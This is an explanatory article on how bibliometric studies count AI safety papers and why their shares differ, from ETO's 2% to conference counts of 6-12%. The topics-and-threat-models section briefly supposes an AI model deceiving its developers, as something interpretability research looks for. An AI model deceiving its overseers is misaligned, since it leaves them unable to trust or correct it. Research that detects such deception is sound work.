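# Publication counts of AI safety research by topic and threat model

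## What does a count of AI safety papers measure?

Bibliometrics measures research through its publications, authors and citations. In the past few years, several groups have applied it to AI safety, which is, loosely, research on keeping artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. They pick out the safety papers in a large collection, sort them by topic, and report their share of AI research.

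Estimates of safety's share of AI research vary considerably. *Still a drop in the bucket*, an analysis by Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) with data to the end of 2023, puts it at about 2%. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, found 6.4% among the papers that ten conferences accepted in 2025. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched several of the same conferences for the same year and found about 12%. Growth of the field may explain part of the difference between ETO's figure and the later ones, but it cannot explain why the two figures for 2025 differ by a factor of about two.

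All three figures can be correct because each is a fraction that depends on four choices: which papers to search (the corpus), what to divide by (the denominator), what to count as safety (the definition), and how to apply that definition to thousands of papers without reading them all (the classifier).

### What to search and what to divide by

*Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research* (Aiken, Dunham and colleagues, 2024) describes the corpus ETO searches as more than 260 million publications from six scholarly databases, with duplicate records of the same article merged. The corpus covers every discipline, so it includes both a hospital's study of a diagnostic model and a theory paper from a machine-learning conference. For the safety count, ETO keeps only articles with an English title or abstract. The count also misses work that companies or armed forces never publish. ETO's *Documentation*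 lists this limit for the Research Almanac, the public dashboard that carries these numbers.

Conference proceedings make a far smaller and more clearly defined corpus, because the organisers publish a list of accepted papers, all of which have passed peer review. Two teams can still differ on which papers to include. Silva and Oduro's corpus holds 69,290 main-track papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 102,329 papers from twelve venues over the same years, although the 2025 proceedings of two of the largest conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, were not yet available. They included workshops, demonstrations and tutorials where the proceedings did, as well as Findings, a companion series of language-processing papers. Silva and Oduro left all of these out. Both teams excluded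 preprints. Roytburg and Miller did so because preprints have not gone through peer review and because many authors post a preprint while a conference is considering the same paper, which would then be counted twice.

A share is the number of safety papers divided by all papers in the same corpus and year, so the corpus usually determines the denominator. For a conference, the denominator is the list of accepted papers. For ETO, it is "AI research", which someone has to define. Aiken and colleagues use a trained model for this too, so both the numerator and the denominator depend on a judgement about relevance.

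That denominator is easy to underestimate. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports nearly 200,000 English-language articles on AI in medicine published between 2019 and 2024, roughly 10% of AI research, which implies a total of about two million articles. The ten conferences in Silva and Oduro's corpus accepted 20,160 papers in 2025. Most of ETO's two million articles apply AI to some other subject, and few of their authors would consider safety research a neighbouring specialty. A 2% share of those articles and a 6% share among machine-learning specialists could therefore both be correct, even if every paper is labelled correctly.

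The total number of papers also matters. The ten conferences accepted almost three times as many papers in 2025 as in 2020, so Silva and Oduro report shares to separate growth in safety research from growth in the conferences. Dividing by a narrower set of papers would give a larger share. Chalkidis and Søgaard found over 2,000 safety papers in proceedings of about 18,000 papers, about 9,000 of which concerned generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. If most of the safety papers are among those 9,000, safety's share of generative-AI research is near a fifth.

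### What to call safety

No journal or professional body sets a standard definition of AI safety. ETO wrote its own deliberately broad definition with subject experts. It covers research on getting AI systems to do what they are meant to do, with few harmful side effects, in real-world use. This includes research on driving systems that fail in fog and credit-scoring models that discriminate by race, since ETO assumes that developers do not intend outcomes a reasonable outsider would condemn. The definition excludes most work on privacy-preserving machine learning, philosophical argument about what fairness is, and research agendas. It also excludes papers on how AI might eventually destabilise governments, because ETO counts only the direct effects of deployed systems.

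In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro define safety as aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. Misalignment is harm caused by a system pursuing aims its developers did not intend, and misuse is harm that people deliberately cause with an AI system. Silva and Oduro put discrimination and privacy in a separate class called ethics, and the reliability of ordinary, narrow models in a third. Their definition therefore excludes both the credit-scoring model and the driving system. They chose it because AI companies use something close to it in the policies that determine when the companies must act on a risk.

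Chalkidis and Søgaard use a list of search terms to decide which papers count as AI safety research. The core terms are "safe", "harm", "threat", "risk", "red teaming", "adversarial attack" and "jailbreak" (a trick that gets a model to ignore its restrictions), and they add terms for particular areas such as toxicity, fairness and misinformation. In practice this definition is broad, as ETO's is, but unlike ETO's it favours harms that have a familiar name.

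A definition also has to specify how much of a paper must be about safety. ETO requires safety to be the main subject, so an unrelated article that ends with a short impact assessment does not count. Silva and Oduro scored each candidate paper from 1 (safety is a side note) to 3 (safety is the primary goal) and dropped those that scored 1, almost a third of the safety candidates. A keyword search of titles or abstracts has no comparable rule, so it can include a paper that mentions safety only in a single sentence of motivation.

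### How a classifier decides

Three kinds of classifier are in use. They are easiest to compare on an example, here an invented abstract:

> Accurately aligning chest scans taken months apart helps doctors see whether a tumour has grown. We present a network that aligns scans even from hospitals whose equipment wasn't represented in its training data, which lowers the risk of a missed diagnosis.

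The simplest method is to write a list of keywords and count every paper that contains at least one. The invented abstract contains "risk", and a list that included "alignment" would group it with papers on human values. Anyone can inspect the list and rerun the count, but Aiken and colleagues note that keyword lists take a lot of work to build and maintain, and that they become outdated as vocabulary changes.

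ETO used a trained model, which learns from examples. Its staff labelled articles as safety or not, then wrote simple rules, many based on keywords, that approximated those judgements. ETO kept the rules that were right at least 74% of the time when they flagged a paper. It used them to roughly label a much larger set of articles, then trained a model on those labels. The model sorted every English-language AI article in the corpus. It would probably accept the invented abstract, for a reason unrelated to the word "alignment". Coping with equipment absent from the training data is robustness, which ETO's definition includes, and the staff would have labelled similar papers as safety. This is uncertain because nobody can tell what the model would decide by inspecting it, as they could with a list.

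Silva and Oduro gave a language model the title and abstract of every paper, along with written definitions of four classes. They chose this method because the same word can mean different things: "alignment" can be image registration (laying one picture over another so that they match) or value alignment, and "bias" can be statistical or social. A cheap first pass screened all 69,290 papers. A second pass, with instructions of about 4,100 words and worked examples of borderline cases, covered only the papers that the first had kept, which cost about 81% less than using the long instructions on every paper. Even with a language model, the classification depends on the definition chosen. Under Silva and Oduro's definitions, the invented abstract is not safety because it describes a reliable narrow model. Under ETO's definition, the same language model would very likely classify it as safety.

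Some counts combine keyword filtering with classification by a language model. Roytburg and Miller kept papers that matched at least one of 114 safety terms or 102 ethics terms, then had a language model judge the matches. This saves money, but the second step cannot recover a paper that the keywords missed.

A classifier's precision is the fraction of the papers it labels as safety that really are safety papers, and its recall is the fraction of real safety papers that it labels as safety. A classifier that Aiken and colleagues built for cybersecurity research has a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.75, so 80 of every 100 papers it selects are cybersecurity papers, and it finds 75 of every 100 cybersecurity papers. Both numbers depend on a human judgement of which papers "really" belong, so they measure how closely the classifier follows one definition, not whether that definition is good.

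### Topics and threat models

Most counts divide safety papers by topic. Eight topics come up repeatedly, and the broad and narrow definitions treat several of them differently.

| Topic | What it does | ETO's broad definition | Silva and Oduro's narrow definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Keeps a model's outputs correct when inputs are noisy, unfamiliar or chosen by an attacker | Included | Included for language models and agents; attacks on narrow vision models count as reliability |
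| Interpretability | Works out what happens inside a model between input and output | Included, under explainability | Included where it gives general insight into how models reason |
| Alignment training | Trains a model further so that it acts on human intentions and values | Included | Included |
| Scalable oversight | Helps people supervise systems whose work they cannot easily check | Fits under monitoring and control | Included |
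| Red-teaming | Attacks a system on purpose to find inputs that make it misbehave | Fits under testing and adversarial inputs | Included |
| Safeguards | Block harmful requests or outputs while a model is in use | Fits under monitoring and control | Included |
| Governance | Develops rules, standards and institutions for those who build and use AI | Included if it bears directly on how systems behave; public-policy research usually is not | Split between safety and ethics |
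| Fairness | Measures and reduces worse treatment of some groups of people | Included, except for theory about what fairness is | Counted as ethics, with an exception for work mainly on frontier-model safety |

Papers on the same topic can address different threat models, which are accounts of who or what causes a harm, by what route, and to whom. In interpretability, for example, a researcher might look inside a model for signs that it is deceiving its developers, which is a misalignment threat. Another might use the same tools to prevent misuse, by locating what a model knows about making a pathogen so that developers can remove it before somebody asks for it. A third could use them to show that an image generator associates certain jobs with one race, and Silva and Oduro's corpus includes a 2024 paper that applies an interpretability method for image generators to the analysis of bias.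 Roytburg and Miller make the related observation that researchers in the ethics tradition work on "transparency" and those in the safety tradition on "interpretability", though both are dealing with opaque models.

Many papers never state a threat model. In Silva and Oduro's safety class, only 2% of the abstracts of interpretability papers mention any harm to people or social groups. One can guess at the purpose of the other papers, but a classifier that reads abstracts has little evidence of their threat models.

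A single threat can also involve several research topics. Someone worried about AI-assisted weapons would want red-teaming to find out whether a model gives dangerous help, safeguards to block it, and governance to make companies check. Silva and Oduro's list includes both types of research, such as red-teaming, and threats, such as biorisk, but each paper gets only one primary topic. A paper that red-teams a model for pathogen instructions may well be counted under red-teaming, so the biorisk count is a poor guide to how many papers deal with biological threats. Most of their topics also don't show how much work addresses cybercrime. Chalkidis and Søgaard instead sort papers by area of harm: discrimination and hate speech, harmful content, malicious use, false information, and damage to users' thinking and mental health. Their breakdown doesn't show how much interpretability research there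 is.

### Who uses the counts

Funders use such counts to find neglected areas, because they expect an extra grant to achieve more where few people are working. But a low count may not mean neglect if the categories mix topics with threats, as the biorisk case shows, or if a topic's researchers publish elsewhere.

Governments use the figures as background for regulation and for comparisons between countries. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* (2024) brought ETO's 2% figure into the policy debate, contrasting it with the prominence of safety research in arguments for new rules. ETO advises against using publication data alone to judge which country is ahead in a technology. A similar caution applies to companies. *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* compares AI developers by the safety share of their research, and describes its measurements as accurate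 but dubiously connected to what one actually wants to know.

Critics of the field's priorities have made some of the most detailed counts. Several of these counts draw on what Roytburg and Miller call the distraction argument, that attention to unlikely catastrophes draws money and talent away from harms people already suffer. Chalkidis and Søgaard counted papers to show how few deal with loss of skills and addiction among AI users. Silva and Oduro did so to show that safety research overlooks harm to Black communities. A definition chosen for an argument can produce the result. Silva and Oduro concede that, because they class social bias under ethics, research on race falls outside safety partly by definition. *Whose Safety?* therefore adds three measures that do not depend on the class label: how often safety papers mention race, what vocabulary each abstract uses for racial harm, and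 which conferences publish the work.

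## How much AI safety research does a very broad count find?

ETO launched the Research Almanac in May 2023 as a general dashboard of trends in AI research, not to support a case about the field's priorities. ETO suggested that users look up, among other things, the share of English-language AI research that deals with safety. The Almanac's latest data imply about 56,000 safety articles between 2019 and 2024, or roughly 3% of AI research. The better-known figure of 2% comes from two earlier editions of the same count.

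### From 280 million articles to a safety label

The Almanac draws on the Merged Academic Corpus, which now holds over 280 million articles. ETO assembles it from five sources: The Lens, Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex, Papers with Code and the preprint server arXiv. Working papers and preprints count as articles, so a paper can enter the corpus without peer review. A paper often appears first as a preprint and later in a conference's proceedings. ETO merges the two records if, for example, they match on both title and abstract, or on the title plus the year or the authors' surnames. The merged article takes the earliest year on record, so a paper posted in December 2022 and presented in July 2023 counts towards 2022.

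ETO then keeps the articles that have an English title or abstract. About half the articles in the corpus have no abstract in any language, so a classifier can use only their titles. Coverage is weakest for Chinese research. Many Chinese papers appear only in domestic journals, some of which ETO can no longer search.

The next step is to find the AI articles. Authors who post on arXiv tag their papers by subject, and arXiv's editors correct the tags. ETO trained models on the titles and abstracts of these papers, then ran the models over everything in the corpus from 2010 onwards.

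To find safety research, ETO staff then read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and labelled each one as relevant to AI safety or not. The articles came from the AI part of the corpus and from conferences, workshops and open-source repositories with some connection to safety. These were too few to train a good model, so ETO added 15,000 unlabelled AI articles and wrote 83 labelling functions, simple rules that each vote on whether an article is safety research. Sixty-nine of them checked for particular words, patterns or publication years, and the other 14 checked which group of similarly worded articles a paper belonged to. An article received about five votes on average, and the votes conflicted on roughly one article in ten.

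ETO used software to combine the votes into rough labels, then trained its final model on those labels. The model can learn from wording that none of the 83 rules mentions, which is the main reason to train one instead of using the rules directly.

Outsiders cannot search the corpus because ETO licenses parts of it from commercial providers. But ETO has released the same classifier's labels for the articles in OpenAlex, so anyone can look up the label for a particular paper there.

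### What the staff were looking for

ETO staff counted research as safety if it aims to prevent the failures that may occur when a system behaves differently in real use than it did in development, for example because the data or requirements change or someone feeds it malicious inputs. This definition covers robustness, interpretability and reward learning, the areas that *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022) examines. Reward learning tries to give a system the right goal when its designers cannot write that goal down precisely. The definition also covers topics such as bias and monitoring, coordination between AI systems and people, and even training courses for users if the courses affect how a deployed system performs.

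The count covers many topics, but it includes only work directly linked to safety. A method for making a system follow utilitarian values would probably count, but a paper arguing that utilitarianism is the best moral theory and that AI developers should therefore adopt it probably would not. The count excludes training algorithms that make models more accurate in general, even though accuracy helps with robustness. It also excludes research that uses AI to solve a safety problem in another field, such as detecting intruders on a computer network.

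The definition excludes most privacy and public-policy work. It also excludes bibliometrics, including ETO's own analyses of AI safety research. The rule is to leave out any article whose subject is unclear.

If AI safety means preventing catastrophe, this count includes a lot of work that belongs elsewhere, such as audits of biased hiring tools, and omits much of the relevant writing on how governments should regulate powerful systems.

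### Three editions of the count

ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* came out in April 2024 and covered 2017–2022. In 2025 ETO changed the period covered to 2018–2023, and in 2026 it updated the dashboard with data for 2019–2024.

In the latest edition, ETO lists 11,829 safety articles with at least one author at an American organisation, or 21% of all safety articles, which implies a total of about 56,000. Its page for AI as a whole lists 459,932 articles with a Chinese affiliation, or 25%, which implies a total of about 1.8 million.

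| | 2017–2022 | 2018–2023 | 2019–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety articles | about 30,000 | about 45,000 | about 56,000 |
| Share of AI research | 2% | about 2% | about 3% |
| Safety articles with an American affiliation | 40% | 30% | 21% |
| Safety articles with a Chinese affiliation | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Top-cited safety articles with an American affiliation | 58% | 44% | 30% |
| Top-cited safety articles with a Chinese affiliation | 20% | 18% | 16% |

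"Top-cited" means among the 10% of each year's safety articles with the most citations. European organisations accounted for 19% of all safety articles in the first edition and 18% in the second.

ETO counted more than 130,000 articles on large language models from 2019 to 2024, over twice as many as on safety. It counted about 23,000 on autonomy, which covers self-driving vehicles and systems of several cooperating agents.

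### How a fast-growing field stayed at 2%

The number of safety articles published each year grew by 315% between 2017 and 2022, and by 312% between 2018 and 2023. Safety still made up only about 2% of AI research in both editions because, as ETO points out, AI research as a whole was growing too.

That is only part of the explanation, because AI research grew much more slowly, by 121% between 2017 and 2022 according to ETO's *The state of global AI research*. Over those five years, safety output rose to 4.15 times its 2017 level and AI output to 2.21 times, so safety's share of AI research grew by a factor of about 1.9.

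The share looks flat because ETO pools six years of articles into one figure and rounds it. The first edition found about 30,000 safety articles among 1.2 million AI articles, or 2.5%. If both counts grew at steady rates, the share rose from about 1.7% in 2017 to about 3.2% in 2022. The second edition shared five of its six years with the first, so its average could not change much, even though ETO found an especially big jump in safety research in 2023. The current share is therefore probably higher than the pooled figure. Conference proceedings give cleaner year-by-year figures.

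The 3% in the latest edition is consistent with a rising share, but some of the increase may come from changes in ETO's data. The country figures show how large those changes can be.

### Why the editions do not line up

The apparent halving of the American share of safety research over three editions cannot be a real decline, judging by ETO's own numbers. In the second edition, 30% of 45,000 articles had an American affiliation, or about 13,500. The third edition has 11,829. Its window drops 2018 and adds 2024, so American organisations would have had to publish well over a thousand fewer safety articles in 2024 than in 2018. But ETO also reports that American output grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024.

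The underlying data must have changed between the editions, and ETO reports updating its sources and the model that matches authors to organisations in October 2025. The corpus that Aiken and colleagues described in 2024 drew on six databases, including Clarivate's Web of Science, which is not among the current five.

Missing affiliations also lower the country shares. ETO credits an article to every country where one of its authors has a listed affiliation, so an article with no recorded affiliation counts toward the worldwide total but not toward any country. The ten leading countries account for at most 56% of the safety articles in the latest edition. Some of the rest come from smaller producers and some have no known country, so each country's share is best treated as a minimum.

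Counts for the end of each window may also be too low, because databases take time to add new papers. ETO warns that its figures for the most recent two years may be materially incomplete. A later edition can therefore report a higher count for the same year than an earlier one did.

Comparisons within one edition are safer because the same methods produced all the numbers. Dividing each country's safety articles by its AI articles in the latest edition gives a safety share of about 4.5% for the United States, 3.9% for Germany, 1.5% for China and 1.2% for India. China's output of safety articles grew by 365% between 2019 and 2024, so its share may not stay low. These shares cover only English-language research, so they don't show how much safety work is published in Chinese.

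Citation averages need similar care. The average safety article had 33 citations in the first edition and 28 in the second, against 16 for the average AI article in both. Part of that gap reflects who writes the papers. American organisations contribute a larger share of safety research than of AI research, and their articles attract more citations on any AI topic. Within countries, the latest edition shows a smaller advantage:

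| Affiliation | Citations per safety article | Citations per AI article |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 48.1 | 33.9 |
| China | 35.5 | 22.3 |
| United Kingdom | 37.8 | 34.2 |
| Germany | 32.3 | 27.1 |

A small group of papers also raises the averages. Of the 11,829 American safety articles, 1,643 are in the top-cited group, and they received about two thirds of all citations. The others averaged about 18 citations each.

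### Where adversarial machine learning fits

The 2026 update gave adversarial machine learning its own page. This field covers how an attacker can make a model fail, for example by altering an image slightly or planting bad examples in the training data, and how to defend against such attacks. ETO lists 8,984 articles from 2019 to 2024 with a Chinese affiliation. That is 27% of the total, which implies about 33,000 articles worldwide. American organisations contributed 6,064. Their annual output fell by 9% over the period, while Chinese output roughly doubled.

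ETO's AI safety count leaves out many articles on adversarial machine learning, even though its definition of safety includes research on adversarial inputs. China has 8,984 articles on adversarial machine learning but only 6,772 on AI safety, so at least 2,200 of the adversarial machine learning articles are not in the safety count. India has the same pattern, with 3,848 and 2,327.

The most likely reason is that the two pages use different classifiers. For most research fields, ETO compares the wording of an article with a description of the field, and it probably did something similar here. That method could pick up papers on generative adversarial networks, which produce images by training two models against each other and involve no attacker. The safety classifier may also miss real work on attacks.

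This uncertainty does not change the overall result much. Even if the two sets did not overlap and every article in both was safety research, they would total about 89,000 articles, or about 5% of AI research.

### How wrong could the total be?

The safety classifier's errors could matter more. ETO tested it on articles that staff had labelled by hand and reports a precision of 73.1% and a recall of 79.8%. If those rates held for the whole corpus, about 15,000 of the 56,000 safety articles would not belong there, and the classifier would have missed about 10,000 that do. These errors would largely cancel out, so the true total would be about 51,000.

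ETO's published scores probably do not hold for the whole corpus, because precision depends on how common safety papers are in the set being sorted. ETO picked many of its test articles for their possible connection to safety. Together, the scores imply that about three in ten test articles were safety papers, roughly ten times the proportion in AI research generally, and that the model wrongly flagged about 13% of the rest. At that rate, it would have produced more than 200,000 false positives among 1.8 million AI articles, four times the number of articles it actually labelled as safety.

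So the model must be much more accurate on ordinary AI articles. That is plausible, because a paper on forecasting crop yields is easier to rule out than one on the reliability of image recognition. But if the model wrongly flags even 1% of non-safety articles, about 18,000 of the 56,000 are false positives. At 2%, nearly two thirds are. ETO gives scores only for its test set, so it is unclear which rate is closer to the truth. Hand-checking a fresh random sample of the articles that the model labelled as safety would settle the question with fairly little work.

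Even then, people would disagree about some of the articles. When ETO's colleagues independently relabelled 256 of them, they agreed with the original label 75% of the time. If 30% of those articles were safety papers, two people labelling at random in that proportion would agree 58% of the time. The definition clearly guided the annotators, but it left many cases open. ETO tells readers to treat all its safety numbers as estimates.

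### The 2% figure in the press

ETO shared its first analysis exclusively with Semafor, which took the 2% figure as a sign that there was more talk about AI safety than hard data. Semafor was fairly careful about the method, noting that ETO used a broad definition that went beyond existential risk, that the count required judgement calls, and that some safety research never becomes a public paper. It also disclosed that ETO's parent centre had received over $100 million from Open Philanthropy, a charity whose main backer is a prominent advocate of AI safety.

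The article did not explain that the 2% was a share of AI research in every discipline, so readers could easily mistake it for a share of the work at AI companies. Semafor also reported that safety papers had more than quadrupled, but not that they had grown faster than AI research as a whole, which means safety's share must have been rising. It gave safety's share as 5% of American AI papers and 1% of Chinese ones without mentioning that ETO counts only research with an English title or abstract.

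DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* treated the figure as an imbalance and discussed how to correct it. It said that whether to correct it depends on whether AI safety is a risk comparable to nuclear war or pandemics. ETO's 2% includes papers on biased credit scores and on cars that misread road signs, most of which have little to do with risks of that kind, so the share of AI articles about catastrophic risk is probably well below 2%. DailyAI also said that published papers might understate the work being done, because the largest technology companies do extensive safety research internally and never publish it.

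## How large is safety's share at the main AI conferences?

About 6% of papers at the main AI conferences in 2025 were about safety in the narrow sense, up from about 1% in 2022. These figures come from two counts in which a language model read every title and abstract. Silva and Oduro's study covers ten conferences. The conference tracker, a public dataset from 2026, covers three of them: ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the leading machine learning conferences.

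Two keyword counts that include a wider range of work show higher shares and far less growth. One is by Chalkidis and Søgaard, and the other is in the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of AI from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI).

| Count | Corpus | Definition | Classifier | Share in 2022 | Share in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference tracker | ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS | Narrow | Language model | 1.0% | 6.1% |
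| Silva and Oduro | Ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and ethics | Narrow | Language model, two passes | About 0.7% (2021 and 2022 together) | 6.4% |
| Chalkidis and Søgaard | ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS and the main language-processing conferences | Broad, based on named harms | Keywords | 9% | 12% |
| Stanford HAI, all responsible AI | ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS, AAAI, AIES, FAccT | Privacy, fairness, transparency, and security and safety | Keywords | About 10.5% (estimate) | About 9.5% (estimate) |
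| Stanford HAI, security and safety only | Same six conferences | Attacks, misuse and reliability | Keywords | About 4.3% (estimate) | About 4.0% (estimate) |

### Three conferences since 2019

The tracker covers 55,794 papers. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, assigned each paper to one of four classes: safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. It put 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, in the safety class.

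| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The number of safety papers rose by a factor of 15.5 between 2022 and 2025. The conferences accepted 2.45 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2022, and safety's share of those papers grew by a factor of 6.3 (2.45 × 6.3 ≈ 15.5). If safety's share had stayed the same, there would have been about 118 safety papers in 2025 instead of 744.

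The conferences accepted between 20% and 30% of submissions throughout the period, so most of the extra papers must have come from extra submissions, and standards fell little, if at all.

Safety's share rose most sharply between 2023 and 2024, when it nearly tripled. Authors submit papers roughly half a year before each conference, so they wrote most of the 2024 papers in 2023 and early 2024, after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Since 2024, the share has risen by about two percentage points a year.

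The 2026 row understates the growth in the number of safety papers because it leaves out NeurIPS, which meets in December. The total rose by a third, from 744 papers at three conferences in 2025 to 999 at two in 2026. ICLR and ICML accepted about 7,000 papers in 2025, according to Silva and Oduro's figures, and the tracker's developers found that safety's share is similar at all three conferences, so those two probably had around 430 safety papers that year. Their combined number would therefore have more than doubled by 2026. Leaving out NeurIPS has less effect on safety's share, because the share is similar at each conference.

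The tracker's developers also report that safety's share has grown about 25-fold since 2019. That figure is sensitive to small errors because it is based on only nine safety papers from 2019. If the model had missed four others, the growth would be about 17-fold.

The 6.3-fold growth in safety's share since 2022 is sensitive to small labeling errors. If the model wrongly labeled 0.5% of all other papers as safety, about 25 of the 48 safety papers in 2022 would be mistakes, but only about 60 of the 744 in 2025. Without those mistakes, the share would have grown 12-fold, but the increase in percentage points would still be 5.1. For a topic that starts near zero, the change in percentage points is therefore the more reliable figure to quote.

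That error rate is only an illustration. The tracker's developers published the model's reasoning for every safety paper, so anyone can check individual labels, but they did not report precision or recall alongside the totals. They caution against treating the results as a study of the whole field, since the corpus has no preprints, workshop papers or blog posts. They see the counts as a measure of how far safety has become part of mainstream AI research.

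### Ten conferences and a second pass

Silva and Oduro cover the tracker's three conferences from 2020 to 2025 and add seven others: AAAI, a general AI conference; three on language processing (ACL, EMNLP and NAACL); and three on ethics and society (FAccT, AIES and EAAMO). The three ethics conferences contributed only 2.5% of the 69,290 papers.

The first pass picked out 3,172 safety candidates, or 4.6% of the corpus. The second pass dropped those in which safety was a side note and confirmed 2,182. The number of confirmed papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of that year's papers) to 126 in 2021 and 2022 combined (0.7%), 160 in 2023 (1.5%), 580 in 2024 (4.0%) and 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%).

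These shares are very close to the tracker's, which were 1.5%, 4.2% and 6.1% in the last three years. The two teams also calculated their shares from similar totals of accepted papers. For ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS combined, their totals are the same in 2020, 2022 and 2023, and differ by one paper in 2024 and by 70 in 2025. The only sizeable gap is in 2021, at about 300 papers.

The agreement on shares is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because both teams used models from the DeepSeek family and gave their four classes almost identical names. If those models tend to misclassify a certain kind of paper, or if the shared scheme divides the classes oddly, both counts will have the same error.

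Silva and Oduro tested their labels against a model from a different family, Google's Gemma 4. On a sample weighted to match the corpus, the two models agreed 98% of the time on whether the first pass should drop a paper or keep it as either safety or ethics. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.89.

The models agreed less on the second pass, which checked whether a paper treats its safety or ethics concern as more than a side note. Their labels matched 85% of the time, but kappa was only 0.46 because most candidates met this criterion, so two raters would often agree by chance.

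One of the two authors then reviewed the cases where the models disagreed. She agreed with the study's model in 29 of 34 cases on the side-note question, but in only 12 of 30 on the first pass. In the other 18, the model had kept a paper she would have dropped, such as one about the security of a narrow model. The first pass was meant to err in this direction, since the second can correct such errors. She did not review papers on which both models agreed, so she could not catch mistakes they shared.

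The second pass greatly affects how fast safety's share seems to have grown. Silva and Oduro report that the confirmed share is about 1.5 to 2 percentage points below the first-pass share in every year. They take this as a sign that the upward trend is real, and both shares do rise by about six percentage points. In relative terms, however, the confirmed share grew 13-fold between 2020 and 2025, whereas adding back the candidates that the second pass dropped gives fourfold growth, from roughly 2% to 8%.

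Silva and Oduro's explanation is that, as the field grew, papers that touched on safety went from mostly doing so in passing in 2020 to mostly making it a main goal by 2025. This is plausible, but it depends on the label that the two models agreed on least.

### A keyword count of named harms

Chalkidis and Søgaard searched the titles and abstracts of papers from ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS and the language-processing conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They found about 600 safety papers in 2022, or 9% of the total, and over 2,000 in 2025, or about 12%.

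The number of safety papers therefore rose about 3.5-fold. Over the same three years, the conferences grew about 2.7-fold and safety's share grew by only a third. In the tracker's data, by contrast, the share grew much faster than the conferences. A list that includes "risk" and "harm" already matched many papers in 2022 that the narrow definition excludes, so the share had less room to grow.

Counted the same way, papers on generative AI grew from about 900 in 2022 to about 9,000 in 2025. The ratio of safety papers to generative AI papers fell from two for every three to fewer than one for every four. This doesn't mean that generative AI researchers lost interest in safety, because the two groups overlap and many of the 2022 safety papers probably concerned other kinds of models. The figures do show that safety's share of all papers can rise while its size relative to the most popular subject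 falls.

Chalkidis and Søgaard could not check thousands of matches by hand, so they looked over the results and narrowed the terms that produced obvious mistakes, for instance replacing "child" with "child abuse" and "child harassment". They say this is good enough for their purpose, which is to show general trends rather than precise numbers.

Their search may also miss a lot. They ran it separately on FAccT, a conference about fairness, accountability and transparency, and found that safety papers made up about 15%, which is surprisingly low given that "fairness" is one of their search terms. Stanford HAI, which also started from keywords, classed 67% of FAccT's 2025 papers as responsible AI.

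### Responsible AI in Stanford's index

Stanford's AI Index counts papers on responsible AI rather than safety alone. This category covers privacy and data governance, fairness and bias, transparency and explainability, and security and safety. The latest edition came out on 13 April 2026, according to AIhub's *2026 AI Index Report released* (2026). That edition gives totals for six conferences from 2019 to 2025.

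Reuel (2025) gives the fullest account of the method in the previous year's edition, *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*. The team collected papers that contained certain keywords, and people then checked that each paper belonged in its category. The security and safety keywords include "safety", "attacks", "red teaming", "cybersecurity" and "fraud detection". The manual check should remove most false matches, but it would not recover papers that the keywords missed. A paper can also belong to more than one category.

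The number of responsible-AI papers rose from 329 in 2019 to 992 in 2023, 1,278 in 2024 and 1,521 in 2025. Stanford HAI gives shares for individual conferences but not for all six together. Dividing its totals by Silva and Oduro's counts of accepted papers at the same conferences gives an estimate:

| Year | Accepted papers | Responsible-AI papers | Estimated share | Security and safety papers | Estimated share |
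|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,417 | 489 | 9.0% | 168 | 3.1% |
| 2021 | 6,253 | 644 | 10.3% | 215 | 3.4% |
| 2022 | 6,646 | 696 | 10.5% | 285 | 4.3% |
| 2023 | 8,580 | 992 | 11.6% | 276 | 3.2% |
| 2024 | 11,738 | 1,278 | 10.9% | 521 | 4.4% |
| 2025 | 15,945 | 1,521 | 9.5% | 641 | 4.0% |

The two sources may not include exactly the same conference tracks, but the mismatch seems small. Applying Stanford HAI's 2025 share for each conference to Silva and Oduro's denominators gives about 1,480 papers, within 3% of the published total.

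By these figures, the number of responsible AI papers more than doubled between 2022 and 2025, but their share fell slightly because the conferences grew faster. Stanford HAI describes the growth as consistent, which is true of the number of papers. It also notes that responsible AI makes up only about 8% of the papers at each of the four general conferences (AAAI, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS), a share it describes as flat since 2019.

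The share is less stable at individual conferences than "flat" suggests. Reuel found that between 2023 and 2024, the responsible-AI share fell from 13.8% to 9.0% at NeurIPS and rose from 3.4% to 8.2% at ICML. At AAAI, it dropped from about 13% to 8% in 2025. Many of the same researchers submit to both NeurIPS and ICML, so the opposite movements there seem more likely to come from changes in how the team collected or matched the papers than from changes in researchers' interests. Pooling the conferences may hide some of these problems, but it does not correct them.

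The security and safety figures are the closest to a count of safety research, but they are hard to reconcile with the tracker's. Stanford HAI found 641 such papers at six conferences in 2025, while the tracker found 744 at three of the six, under a definition that is supposed to be narrow. Stanford HAI's keyword list has no term for alignment and puts interpretability under transparency, so it probably misses much recent safety work while including older kinds of security research.

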